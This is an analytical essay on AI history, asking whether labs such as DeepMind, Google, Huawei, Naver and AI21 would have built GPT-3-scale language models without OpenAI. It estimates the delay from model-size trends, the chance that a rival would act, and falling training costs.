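Geoffrey Irving, who helped design Gopher and is listed last on its paper, had come to DeepMind from OpenAI. He told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that he, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had turned to language at OpenAI to test safety methods in which people and machines talk through a problem. He "carried that forward at DeepMind", where the work again involved scaling up models. Irving therefore had a reason for wanting large language models that was independent of GPT-3's results. But he had developed that reason at OpenAI, so an early start on Gopher would not make the project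 independent of OpenAI as an organisation.

Gopher's training suggests that DeepMind decided on a model of this size after seeing GPT-3. DeepMind trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3, although it had collected about 2.3 trillion. This gave Gopher even less training text per parameter than GPT-3, and a laboratory making its own plan probably would have chosen a different number of tokens.

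Gopher was 39 times larger than the next largest model DeepMind reported alongside it, which had 7.1 billion parameters. OpenAI's step to GPT-3 was much smaller, from 13 billion parameters to 175 billion, or about 13 times. DeepMind could take the bigger step with more confidence because it knew that somebody had already trained a model on that scale and got good results.

DeepMind may also have been in a hurry. To save memory, it stored Gopher's parameters in a low-precision number format, and later found that many of them had gone unchanged over many steps because the adjustments were too small to register. It then investigated the problem with a 417-million-parameter model. With more time to prepare, it might have run that small test before training Gopher.

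DeepMind's reservations about language models are further evidence that something outside the company changed its plans. Kahn (2021) reports in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension* that DeepMind had done far less work on language than OpenAI, Google, Facebook, Microsoft or Baidu. When the company announced Gopher, its researcher Oriol Vinyals told Kahn that it did not think "language or scale is the only way to go". *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) likewise describes language models as part of a broader research portfolio. Yet Gopher took about 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-3. A laboratory with these reservations would have needed a strong reason to use that much compute, and GPT-3's results provided one.

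In *Import AI 277*, Jack Clark describes Gopher as DeepMind's "response to GPT-3". Clark had worked at OpenAI and was by then at Anthropic, so he may have been inclined to see OpenAI as the leader, and he gives no inside information about DeepMind. But his description fits the evidence. DeepMind had probably started some of its language research before May 2020, and probably decided to train a model of GPT-3's size after that.

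### GPT-3 for other languages and customers

Huawei announced PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters, in April 2021. The paper begins by citing GPT-3's success with few-shot learning as an example of what such models can do. Huawei trained PanGu-α on its own processors with its own software, so it could also use the model to demonstrate both, much as NVIDIA had done with Megatron-LM.

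A month later the South Korean internet company Naver announced HyperCLOVA, with 204 billion parameters. Naver presented it as a Korean counterpart to GPT-3 and emphasised that it had learned from thousands of times as much Korean text as GPT-3 had. Naver had installed the supercomputer for this kind of work in October 2020, so the full-size training run almost certainly came after GPT-3. Naver had a good business reason to build a large Korean model, since few companies elsewhere would have done so, but GPT-3 had shown what such a model might be worth.

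The Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1 in August 2021 and sold access to it over the internet, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models* notes that it had 178 billion parameters and a larger vocabulary of tokens. AI21 also changed the proportions of the network, but it compared Jurassic-1 directly with GPT-3. Jurassic-1 is the clearest case of a developer taking a model's scale from OpenAI, because it had only 2% more parameters than GPT-3 and was trained on the same amount of text, about 300 billion tokens.

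Developers may have trained these three models months before releasing them, as DeepMind did with Gopher. But even the first of the three came out eleven months after GPT-3, which left plenty of time to plan and train a model in response.

### Having the means without the motive

By the end of 2021 at least six dense models were larger than GPT-3, including one from the Chinese server maker Inspur. These models show that many organisations had the means to build a model of that size, but they are much weaker evidence that any of them would have chosen to do so without OpenAI's example.

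Gopher shows the difference most clearly, because DeepMind could have trained a similar model earlier. DeepMind trained it on third-generation TPUs, the kind of chip Google had used for T5 in 2019, and fit it into memory with methods from NVIDIA and Microsoft that dated from September and October of that year. The most important change between then and the end of 2020 was that OpenAI published its scaling laws and GPT-3.

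Better hardware may explain more of the timing for other groups. NVIDIA released a faster GPU in May 2020, the same month as the GPT-3 paper, and Naver's supercomputer used that GPU. Large models would therefore have been cheaper for some companies in 2021 even without GPT-3.

This evidence could overstate OpenAI's importance in two ways. A laboratory that had started a huge model in early 2020 would still have cited GPT-3 when it published, and might have changed its plans to match, so its project would look like a response. A laboratory could also have trained a model of GPT-3's size before May 2020 and kept it secret. This is possible, since DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year. But many people have since left the main laboratories and talked about their work there, and no such model has come to light.

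The best evidence about motive therefore comes from what other groups did before GPT-3. NVIDIA wanted to show what its GPUs could do, Microsoft wanted a shared model for its products, and Facebook wanted a better chatbot. All three had reasons to keep building larger models, but none had yet trained a dense language model with more than 17 billion parameters.

The table sorts the models by whether their builders would have had good reason to train a model of that kind and roughly that size if OpenAI had stopped after GPT-1. Dates are publication dates unless otherwise noted.

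| Model | Date | Parameters | Relation to OpenAI | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | May 2019 | 1.5 billion | Clearly prompted | Its builders wanted to detect fake news from models like GPT-2 |
| Gopher | Trained by December 2020, published December 2021 | 280 billion | Clearly prompted | Matches GPT-3's token count; DeepMind had the chips earlier but had not trained such a model |
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | 200 billion | Clearly prompted | Huawei cited GPT-3 as its example, though it also wanted to show its own chips |
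| HyperCLOVA | May 2021 | 204 billion | Clearly prompted | Naver wanted a Korean counterpart to GPT-3 |
| Jurassic-1 | August 2021 | 178 billion | Clearly prompted | AI21 matched GPT-3's scale and sold a competing service |
| CTRL | September 2019 | 1.6 billion | Partly prompted | Salesforce had its own earlier work on general models but used GPT-2's data recipe |
| Megatron-LM, GPT-2 type | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | Partly prompted | NVIDIA wanted to demonstrate its GPUs and chose GPT-2's design to do it |
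| Turing-NLG | February 2020 | 17 billion | Partly prompted | Microsoft wanted one model for many products but followed GPT-2 and Megatron-LM |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 355 million | Apparently independent | Facebook wanted to improve BERT, though it borrowed some methods from GPT-2 |
| Megatron-LM, BERT type | September 2019 | 3.9 billion | Apparently independent | NVIDIA enlarged a Google design and fixed a problem that appeared at larger sizes |
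| Blender | April 2020 | 9.4 billion | Apparently independent | Facebook wanted a better chatbot and was competing with Meena |

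## Would other labs' larger models have shown what GPT-3 showed?

Without OpenAI, the most likely large models would have been successors to BERT and T5, which Google built for fine-tuning, and chatbots like Meena and Blender. A much larger version of one of these would probably have had some of GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in a prompt. It is less certain that anyone would have noticed, because the labs tested these models in ways that could not reveal it.

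### What GPT-3 did with examples

Brown and colleagues tested eight sizes of GPT-3 with an instruction alone, with one worked example, and with as many examples as were useful and would fit in the prompt. The table shows how four of those sizes performed with many examples.

| Test | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 2.0% | 4.5% | 55.5% | 100% | none given |
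| Removing stray symbols from a word | 0.1% | 4.2% | 27.3% | 67.2% | none given |
| Romanian to English (BLEU) | 1.3 | 29.2 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 39.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 7.0% | 32.1% | 57.5% | 71.2% | 68.0%, with document search |
| SuperGLUE (language tests) | 50.2 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 73.2 | 89.0 |

Examples helped much more on some tasks than on others. In the symbol test, the model had to turn a string like "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" back into "succession". The largest model succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction and 67% of the time with examples. Such strings are rare on the web, so the model seems to have worked out the rule from the prompt. On TriviaQA it scored 64.3% without examples, so most of its success came from facts it had absorbed in training. Brown and colleagues left open how often GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt rather than recognising one it has met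 before.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" checked whether GPT-3 had memorised arithmetic. A search of the training text found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit addition problems, and the model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one.

GPT-3 trailed fine-tuned systems badly on SuperGLUE. On the task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance, while the best fine-tuned system scored 76.1%. Brown and colleagues suspected that the training objective was partly to blame, since GPT-3 processes text only from left to right and this task involves looking back and comparing. They had not tried any other objective, because a model that predicts the next token is the easiest kind to prompt.

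### Why the objective and the test matter

BERT was trained to predict hidden tokens, about 15% of each passage, from the text on both sides. This prepares a model well for comparing two sentences but poorly for writing an answer, because there is no text yet to the right of the word being written. Researchers would most likely have fine-tuned a much larger BERT for the same tests as the original and reported higher scores.

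Before fine-tuning, T5 produced only the pieces missing from a passage, each labelled with the gap it filled. Given a list of worked examples at that stage, it would probably have returned a few disconnected fragments. After fine-tuning, it produced proper answers but no longer needed the examples.

Meena was closer to GPT-3, since it learned to predict the next token of a reply. But the people rating its conversation had no reason to test whether it could translate a Romanian sentence after seeing thirty others with their translations.

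### Did the other designs have the ability?

Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, trained several model designs on the same 168 billion tokens with similar amounts of compute, then prompted them without fine-tuning or worked examples. On a set of tests based on those for GPT-3, a GPT-style model averaged 44.2% and a two-part model like T5, trained here to continue text, averaged 39.9%. Guessing would average 32.9%, so the two-part model beat guessing by 7.0 points, about 60% of the GPT-style model's 11.3-point gain.

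These results favour OpenAI's design, but not by a wide margin. Part of the lead came from LAMBADA, which is itself a test of predicting the next word, and on a second set of tests every design scored close to chance. Wang and colleagues excluded models trained to fill gaps from this comparison because they were not suitable for prompting without changes. A laboratory that prompted a giant T5 would probably have found it unsuitable too.

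That verdict may have been too harsh for models like BERT. In *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, Samuel (2024) got DeBERTa to generate text without any further training. DeBERTa is an improved BERT that Microsoft introduced a month after the GPT-3 paper. Samuel put a blank at the end of the prompt, had the model fill it, and repeated the process. Samuel then ran GPT-3's tests on DeBERTa, imagining an "alternative reality" in which a model of this kind had been the first to learn from examples.

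DeBERTa did learn from examples, and it improved with size and with more examples much as GPT-3 did. With one example per task, the 1.5-billion-parameter version averaged 68.4 on SuperGLUE. The full GPT-3 scored 68.9, and the GPT-3 model closest to DeBERTa in size scored 57.8. Training DeBERTa took about three times as much compute as training that smaller model, but only 2.5% as much as training the full GPT-3. DeBERTa was much worse than GPT-3 at answering questions from memory. So a laboratory that scaled up BERT could have found a model that learned from examples, though with different strengths.

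It would also have taken some persistence. Every text given to DeBERTa needs a marker at the end, and the model tends to fill a single blank just before the marker with a full stop, so Samuel had to add two spare blanks. GPT-3's translation prompts also produced nothing meaningful until Samuel replaced them with simpler ones. A researcher who spent an afternoon on this in 2020 could easily have decided that it didn't work. The original BERT could also read only 512 tokens at a time, which leaves little room for examples. DeBERTa represents the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions, so it can handle longer prompts than those it was trained on.

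Samuel published four years after GPT-3, and by then some researchers considered BERT-style models obsolete because they generated text so poorly. That gap probably overstates how long the ability would have gone unnoticed without GPT-3, since anyone who wanted to prompt a model after 2020 could use a GPT-style one. Later work also suggests that the GPT and BERT training objectives complement each other. When given examples in *GPT or BERT* (2024), very small models trained on only one objective did worse than a program that always picks the most common answer, while models trained on both did slightly better than that program.

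### The test was there to be run

Google found the right objective without OpenAI. Its decoder-only model of January 2018, which wrote Wikipedia articles, had also learned to translate names between languages, and Radford and colleagues mention this as an inspiration for GPT-2. Later in 2018, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google tested language models on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. They replaced the pronoun with each possible noun and checked which version the model assigned the higher probability. The method needed no fine-tuning and set a record of 63.7% accuracy. Le later worked on Meena, so at least one member of the Meena team knew that a language model could perform a task without fine-tuning.

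GPT-2 then made the idea easy to see. Radford and colleagues gave it a passage, a conversation about the passage and a final question, and its answers scored 55 out of 100. That matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. They also got it to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:" after the text, and its summaries scored 6.4 points lower without that hint.

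OpenAI called GPT-2's results zero-shot, meaning that the model had no examples to learn from. But the translation prompts contained pairs of English and French sentences, and the general-knowledge prompts contained sample questions with answers. Few-shot prompting was therefore already in a public paper in February 2019, fifteen months before GPT-3. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it also wrote that it expected results on such tasks to improve with more compute and data, and that others had published similar hypotheses.

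Other companies soon had models on which they could have tried prompting with examples. Brown and colleagues found that a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters, given examples, beat Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG on LAMBADA. On this test, the examples more than made up for a sixfold difference in size because they showed that the answer had to be exactly one word, information Turing-NLG was not given.

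Turing-NLG was larger than the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model in the table and took about 70% as much compute to train. It might have come close to that model's 57.5% on TriviaQA if Microsoft had put examples in the prompt. It would probably have done much worse on Romanian, because about 7% of GPT-3's training text was in languages other than English, while Microsoft had copied a mostly English collection.

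GPT-2's results were mostly bad, which gave researchers an understandable reason not to follow them up. It answered 4.1% of general-knowledge questions correctly, and its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Radford and colleagues wrote that for practical purposes this performance was "still far from use-able". But the trend with model size was encouraging, since GPT-2 answered about five times as many questions correctly as the smallest model did. A researcher who wanted the best score in 2019 would still have fine-tuned a model.

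### What Google did with a model of this size

By 2021, Google researchers who wanted a better chatbot had ended up with a general language model almost as large as GPT-3. The model, LaMDA-PT, was a dense decoder-only model with 137 billion parameters. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) report that it was trained on conversations, Wikipedia and web pages, some of which contained computer code. They thank the people who pre-trained it, including Noam Shazeer, several builders of GShard, and Daniel De Freitas, who had started the chatbot Meena.

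This is the best evidence that Google arrived at the same kind of model independently. But Google may have changed course after seeing GPT-3. Meena had been trained only on conversations, and a company interested only in chat might have continued to train on them alone. Wei and colleagues also tested LaMDA-PT with the same prompts that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, so their results are weak evidence of how Google would have tested the model without GPT-3.

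GPT-3 performed much worse with an instruction alone than with examples, and the Google researchers wanted to close that gap. They rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as instructions, such as "Please translate this sentence to French", and fine-tuned LaMDA-PT on them. They then tested the resulting model, FLAN, on kinds of task left out of the fine-tuning. When neither model was given examples, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On 10 of them, FLAN without examples also beat GPT-3 with examples.

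A lab might also have arrived at a general model by fine-tuning on many tasks, as FLAN did. Google and Salesforce were used to fine-tuning, and they could have moved from one task at a time to many without discovering few-shot learning. T5 would have been a good starting point. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on many tasks reversed their ranking of models, so that a two-part model trained to fill gaps, like T5, did best. They also describe T0, a version of T5 fine-tuned this way, which outperformed GPT-style models ten times its size on new tasks.

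OpenAI had considered this route and doubted it. Radford and colleagues noted in 2019 that the most ambitious attempts had combined 10 and 17 pairs of datasets and objectives, and guessed that a model might need hundreds or thousands of pairs before it could handle new tasks. FLAN needed far fewer, though it started from a very large pre-trained model. Wei and colleagues found that the same training helped models with 68 billion parameters or more but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse at new tasks. As with examples in the prompt, a laboratory that tried the method only on small GPT-style models would have had reason to give it up. FLAN and T0 appeared more than a year after GPT-3 and built on interest that it had created, so they show that this route was possible but don't show that anyone would have taken it as early.

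### Size, objective, testing and access

The training objective seems to be the part of GPT-3's demonstration that depended least on OpenAI. Google had trained models to predict the next token before OpenAI did with GPT-1, and DeBERTa shows that another objective could have produced a similar ability.

Some of GPT-3's results required its size. The 13-billion-parameter model got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while GPT-3 got 80%. But much of the rest appeared in models of sizes that NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft had already reached. Without one enormous model, researchers might have discovered few-shot learning over several models and found each step less surprising.

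The method of testing depended much more on OpenAI. Without GPT-3, the GPT-2 paper would still have described how to prompt a model, and someone would probably have tried it on a larger one. Without GPT-2 as well, a researcher would have had to build on scattered hints, such as Trinh and Le's work on pronouns, at a time when fine-tuning gave better scores on almost every benchmark. A model's ability to perform tasks from a prompt could then have gone unnoticed, as it did in DeBERTa.

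OpenAI also chose to sell the public access to GPT-3 over the internet, whereas Google would not let outsiders use Meena. Yet Google and Microsoft published T5 and DeBERTa for anyone to download, so access alone was not enough to reveal the ability. Unlike those two models, GPT-3 let people try an idea by typing a few examples in ordinary language, with no programming or labelled data. Outsiders could therefore find uses for it that OpenAI had not thought to test, which they could not have done with a chatbot kept inside Google.

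## How long would the delay have been without OpenAI?

If OpenAI had not trained GPT-3, another laboratory would probably have trained a comparable model within 6 to 18 months. If OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 either, the delay would more likely have been one to three years. If nobody had founded OpenAI, the delay could have been anything from almost nothing to about four years.

Nobody can check these figures, which come from three rough methods: extending the growth in model size, guessing the chance that a rival would act in a given year, and estimating when the cost would have become easy to approve. Delay here means the time from May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, until someone else would have had a dense language model that predicted text about as well. Others might have taken longer to notice few-shot learning.

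The delay between training a model and publishing it can also be as long as some of these estimates. The GPT-3 and Gopher papers came out 19 months apart, but DeepMind held Gopher back for a year, and a senior member of OpenAI has said that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for months too. The training runs were probably closer to a year apart.

### A few years, and whether they matter

In August 2020, users of a forum about AI risk debated whether OpenAI had caused larger models to appear sooner. One user accepted the view that Google and DeepMind did not believe in scaling, and concluded that much larger models would not have appeared for years without OpenAI.

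Another user replied that no company needs a theory of intelligence to justify spending less than $5 million. NVIDIA had trained its 8.3-billion-parameter model almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have trained Turing-NLG mainly to test its software. Such companies would have kept building bigger models, one paper at a time, because bigger models worked better. The user thought OpenAI's belief in scale had let it make the whole increase at once, but that this had saved a few years at most.

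Gwern Branwen answered that scaling takes both money and fanaticism, and that more of one can make up for less of the other. Branwen's example was AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012. Many companies could have afforded a similar experiment years earlier, but nobody was fanatical enough to try until the hardware cost about $1,000. The other user thought this comparison was out of date, because fanaticism is hard to sustain without results, and by 2020 AI had produced so many results that a company needed much less faith.

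The two were closer than they sounded, because both could accept a delay of a few years. But Gwern thought a delay that long would decide who built advanced AI first, while the other user doubted it would make much difference to safety research.

Gwern also pointed out that 86 days after the GPT-3 paper, nobody had announced a dense model even as large as Turing-NLG. This was weak evidence, since a model takes months to plan, train and publish.

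### Extending the growth in model size

The largest dense model outside OpenAI had 8.3 billion parameters in September 2019 and 17 billion in February 2020. That is one doubling in about five months, or six if we count from NVIDIA's first announcement in August. Getting from there to GPT-3's size takes

log₂(175 ÷ 17) ≈ 3.4 more doublings.

At five to six months each, these take 17 to 20 months, so someone would have reached 175 billion parameters between July and October 2021, a delay of 14 to 17 months.

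Two data points are a poor basis for a trend. If Microsoft had announced Turing-NLG three months later, the doubling would have taken eight months, and the same calculation would give August 2022, about a year later than the original forecast.

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) used many more data points in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, collecting the parameter counts of 238 notable machine-learning models. They found that growth in model size sped up sharply in 2018. They fitted one trend to all the models from 2018 to 2022 and another to those with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The table applies several growth rates, each starting from Turing-NLG in February 2020.

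| Trend | Time to double | 175 billion parameters reached | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| From BERT to Turing-NLG | 2.8 months | November 2020 | 6 months |
| All notable models, 2018–2022 | 4.2 months | April 2021 | 11 months |
| From Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG | 5–6 months | July–October 2021 | 14–17 months |
| Notable models below 20 billion | 7.0–9.8 months | January–November 2022 | 20–29 months |

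None of these shows exactly what would have happened without GPT-3. The trend for all models probably gives too short a delay, because it includes GPT-3 itself and the models that responded to it. The trend for smaller models probably gives too long a delay, because it leaves out any model with more than 20 billion parameters. Both trends also describe the average notable model, while the question is about the largest one.

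Growth might also have slowed just above Turing-NLG's size. Villalobos and colleagues explain that engineers can train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters on a single server with 8 or 16 GPUs. They usually have to split a larger model between servers, which takes a lot of engineering before it brings any benefit. But the practitioners the researchers contacted did not give this as a major reason for their choices, and Microsoft had already published software for much larger models.

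Tenfold jumps like GPT-3's were unusual. Villalobos and colleagues found only about four among language models in their dataset, which goes back to the 1950s. Surprisingly few notable models after GPT-3 had between 20 and 70 billion parameters. They thought the best-supported explanation was that anyone competing with GPT-3 had to build something at least as impressive, so rivals skipped the sizes in between. Without GPT-3, rivals would have had less reason to skip those sizes, and growth would probably have been more gradual.

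The estimated delay disappears if we measure compute instead of parameters. The compute used in Google's largest training run doubled about every two months between BERT and Meena. GPT-3 used only 2.8 times as much compute as Meena, or one and a half doublings, so at this rate Google would have reached GPT-3's compute in about April 2020, a month before the GPT-3 paper. Growth this fast could not have lasted long, but Google would have needed only about three more months of it.

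Google may not even have needed that much. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study gives an equation for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For GPT-3 it gives a loss of about 2.00. A model with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens has the same predicted loss, and training it takes

6 × (1.5 × 10^10) × (1.17 × 10^12) ≈ 1.05 × 10^23 operations.

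That is a third of GPT-3's compute and slightly less than Google used for Meena in December 2019. The model would have been only a little larger than T5, which had already processed a trillion tokens. Google would have needed more than a trillion tokens of fresh text, because the equation assumes that training doesn't keep repeating the same text. Even so, measuring the delay by when someone else reached 175 billion parameters could greatly overstate it.

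### How likely was a rival to act?

Suppose three groups could have trained a model like GPT-3: Google Brain, DeepMind, and Microsoft working with NVIDIA. Suppose also that each had a 30% chance of doing so in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does it in the first year is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%.

We can find the average wait by turning the yearly chance into a constant rate. For one group, this is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36 a year. Three groups together have a rate of 1.07 a year, so the average wait is 1 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 0.93 years, or about 11 months.

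But perhaps all three groups are waiting for the same thing, such as proof that a much larger model does something new. If they would all act at the same time, three groups would act no sooner than one, and the average wait would be 1 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 2.8 years.

The 30% is a guess, so the table also shows a lower and a higher chance.

| Chance per group per year | Average delay if independent | Average delay if they act as one |
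|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 months | 54 months |
| 30% | 11 months | 34 months |
| 40% | 8 months | 23 months |

Doubling each group's chance from 20% to 40% cuts the delay by a little more than half. The delay also changes threefold depending on whether the groups decide independently, and with ten groups it would change tenfold. A long list of rich companies is therefore weaker evidence of a short delay than it seems, because another company shortens the expected delay only if it might act when the others would not.

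The 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3 offer a weak check on the guess. If three independent groups each had a 30% chance per year of training such a model, there was about a 26% chance that none would do so in that time, so it is not surprising that none did. If each had a 50% chance per year, the chance that none would do so was only 7%. Either the yearly chance was well below 50%, or the groups were not independent.

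Their doubts probably had a common source. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen recalls making the common mistake of thinking that algorithms mattered more than compute. In Branwen's view, research papers encouraged this mistake by presenting discoveries as the product of insight and leaving out the trial and error that computing power had made possible. Researchers who had succeeded through trial and error could then assume that other laboratories worked by deep thought. Because researchers at different companies read the same literature, the mistake would have affected several companies at once.

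The evidence that might have corrected doubts about scaling was also the same for every laboratory. *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, by a former DeepMind researcher, says it was "in no way clear in 2019" that lowering the loss on internet text would produce such remarkable abilities. If every laboratory had the same doubt, GPT-3 could remove it for all of them at once. A cluster of even larger dense models appeared in 2021, roughly as we would expect if many groups had been waiting for the same proof, though cheaper hardware may have helped.

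Still, the groups wanted language models for different purposes, so a discovery that didn't prompt one group to act might have prompted another. If we weight the table's two columns equally, a 30% chance per group gives an average delay of about 22 months.

The constant rate is also unrealistic, because runs get cheaper each year and evidence from smaller models accumulates. If the three groups act as one and their rate starts at 0.36 a year but doubles every year, the median delay falls from 23 months to 15. Long delays shrink much more, with the time needed to reach a 95% chance that somebody has acted falling from 8.4 years to 2.8. A delay of five or ten years would therefore require rivals to remain unconvinced while the experiment became cheap and the evidence improved.

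### When would the cost have become routine?

A team that cannot persuade its leaders can wait until the experiment is cheap enough to run without their approval. In June 2020, Li calculated in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* that training GPT-3 once would cost $4.6 million at the prices of Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs.

Owning the hardware can be cheaper than renting it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, charged each project only for the value its chips lost while the project used them. By this method, the hardware for developing GPT-3 cost about $4 million, including experiments and failed attempts. But buying a cluster outright typically costs ten to a hundred times that lost value. Google already had the chips in 2019, while a newcomer would have had to rent them or find far more money to buy them.

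Cottier and colleagues assume that the computing power a dollar buys grows by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so the price of a training run of a fixed size falls by about 28% a year and halves in a little over two years. *AI and Compute*, a report from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, allows for compute per dollar doubling every two to four years. The table applies these rates to Li's figure.

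| Year | Halving every two years | Falling 28% a year | Halving every four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.6 million | $4.6 million | $4.6 million |
| 2022 | $2.3 million | $2.4 million | $3.3 million |
| 2024 | $1.2 million | $1.3 million | $2.3 million |
| 2026 | $0.6 million | $0.7 million | $1.6 million |

If a research team could spend $2 million on one run without special approval, GPT-3 would have become routine in early 2023, based on the middle column. With a limit of $1 million, it would have become routine in early 2025. These dates suggest how long the wait could have been if rivals had never become more willing to pay for scale and had relied only on hardware getting cheaper.

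Google had already trained Meena with 36% as much compute as GPT-3 used, worth about $1.7 million at Li's price. If Google had never been willing to spend more than that on one model, falling hardware prices would have brought GPT-3 within its budget in about March 2023, 34 months after OpenAI published it. Google's limit was probably higher than that and rising, so the delay would probably have been shorter.

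But budgets were growing quickly. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If Google's budget had grown that fast from Meena, with prices also falling, the compute it could afford would have grown

2.4 × 1.38 ≈ 3.3 times a year,

and it would have reached GPT-3's compute in about November 2020. With budgets growing only 1.5-fold a year, the date would be June 2021. The delays are about 6 and 13 months. Microsoft had further to go, because Turing-NLG took only 5% of GPT-3's compute. Even at the faster rate it would have needed until about August 2022.

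The 2.4-fold growth partly reflects GPT-3's own influence. Two years after GPT-3, Branwen (2022) wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that several organisations had built their own versions, and expected $10 million training runs to become an increasingly ordinary operating expense. A training run like GPT-3's became routine mainly because companies were willing to spend more, well before hardware prices were low enough to make it a minor expense. Without GPT-3, budgets would probably have grown more slowly.

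### How much of OpenAI do we remove?

The table applies the methods to three imagined histories. The last column is a judgement, because no formula can properly combine methods that rest on such different guesses.

| What we remove | Trend | Chance of a rival acting | Cost to Google | Plausible delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6–29 months | 11–34 months | 6–13 months | 6–18 months |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 20–32 months | 18–54 months | 13–34 months | 1–3 years |
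| OpenAI | No usable trend | 13–54 months | 13–34 months | 0–4 years |

**GPT-3 alone.** The delay is shortest here because rivals still have GPT-2, Turing-NLG and OpenAI's scaling laws.

Geoffrey Irving has said that DeepMind's researchers had also already begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, though GPT-3 gave the work an organisational push. Without that push, the project could still have produced a large model, perhaps in 2021. This is the main reason to doubt the longer delays in the first row.

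In 2022, a researcher studying the spread of large language models estimated that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than expected, with a 90% range of 5 to 17 months. That estimate is less precise than it looks, because it is a weighted average of three very different figures: two years from the average trend in training compute, two months from a trend that allows for unusually large models, and one year from the impression of someone who had trained large language models. The same researcher guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by about six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

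Removing both GPT-2 and GPT-3 makes the usual trend almost useless, because Megatron-LM's largest model and Turing-NLG followed GPT-2, so they have to be removed too. That leaves T5, which would have had to double in size four times to match GPT-3. At the growth rate of the smaller notable models, those doublings would have taken until some time in 2022 or early 2023, and even that rate includes models that followed GPT-2.

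Each rival would also have been less likely to act without GPT-2's examples of prompting, so the table uses a 20% chance per year. Google could still have afforded the compute by 2021, since Meena did not depend on GPT-2, but it might have used that compute for a better chatbot or a model for fine-tuning.

If nobody had founded OpenAI, its researchers would have worked elsewhere and held the same beliefs. Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI, so he might well have stayed. Amodei also worked at Google, between Baidu and OpenAI. Together with Noam Shazeer and Rafal Jozefowicz, they would have been a strong group in favour of larger language models, at a company with far more computers than OpenAI had.

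Their presence could have shortened the delay. Suppose it raised Google's chance of acting to 50% a year, while DeepMind and Microsoft each had a 10% chance. If the three decided independently, the average delay would be 13 months. In the most favourable case, Google would have built the model about when OpenAI did, or earlier.

But Google already employed people with this conviction and did not give them the compute. Sutskever would have added prestige to Shazeer's case, but he would have faced the same competition for chips, and he might have spent his time on games or robotics instead.

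Radford's path is even harder to guess. He came to OpenAI from a small start-up he had co-founded. Training GPT-1 took a month on eight GPUs, so he could have built something like it almost anywhere, but a start-up would have struggled to pay for its successors. Without GPT-1, other researchers would have had less reason to expect that a better language model would help with many tasks. If this evidence had come late and the believers in scaling had stayed scattered, the delay could have been three or four years.

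### Would later models have come late too?

If GPT-3 had come late, later models might have been delayed by less. Hardware would have kept improving, and a group that waited two years could buy about 1.9 times as much compute with the same money. Branwen argues that the field can make up delays caused by individuals or a weak economy as long as hardware progress continues. The first company to become convinced of scaling could then have gone straight to a model larger than GPT-3.

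This assumes that the hardware would have improved just as fast. Companies bought enormous numbers of AI chips because of GPT-3 and its successors, and chip makers responded to that demand. Laboratories also learn by training large models, and those that started later would have had to gain this experience in less time.

A piece of speculative fiction from 2025 imagines a world without OpenAI, DeepMind or the best-known writers on AI risk, which is a much larger change than removing OpenAI alone. In it, cloud companies introduce modest language models in 2021 as a dull business service. The world reaches the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in 2025, about three years late. Models as large as GPT-4 follow in 2026, also about three years late, but cost much less to train because the chips are better. By 2028 the imagined world has nearly caught up with some of the faster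 forecasts for the real one.

A reader of the story thought this was too slow, because chatbots, translation and faster chips would have drawn engineers to the same ideas. The reader thought a world without the writers on AI risk might have been only six months to a year behind by 2025.
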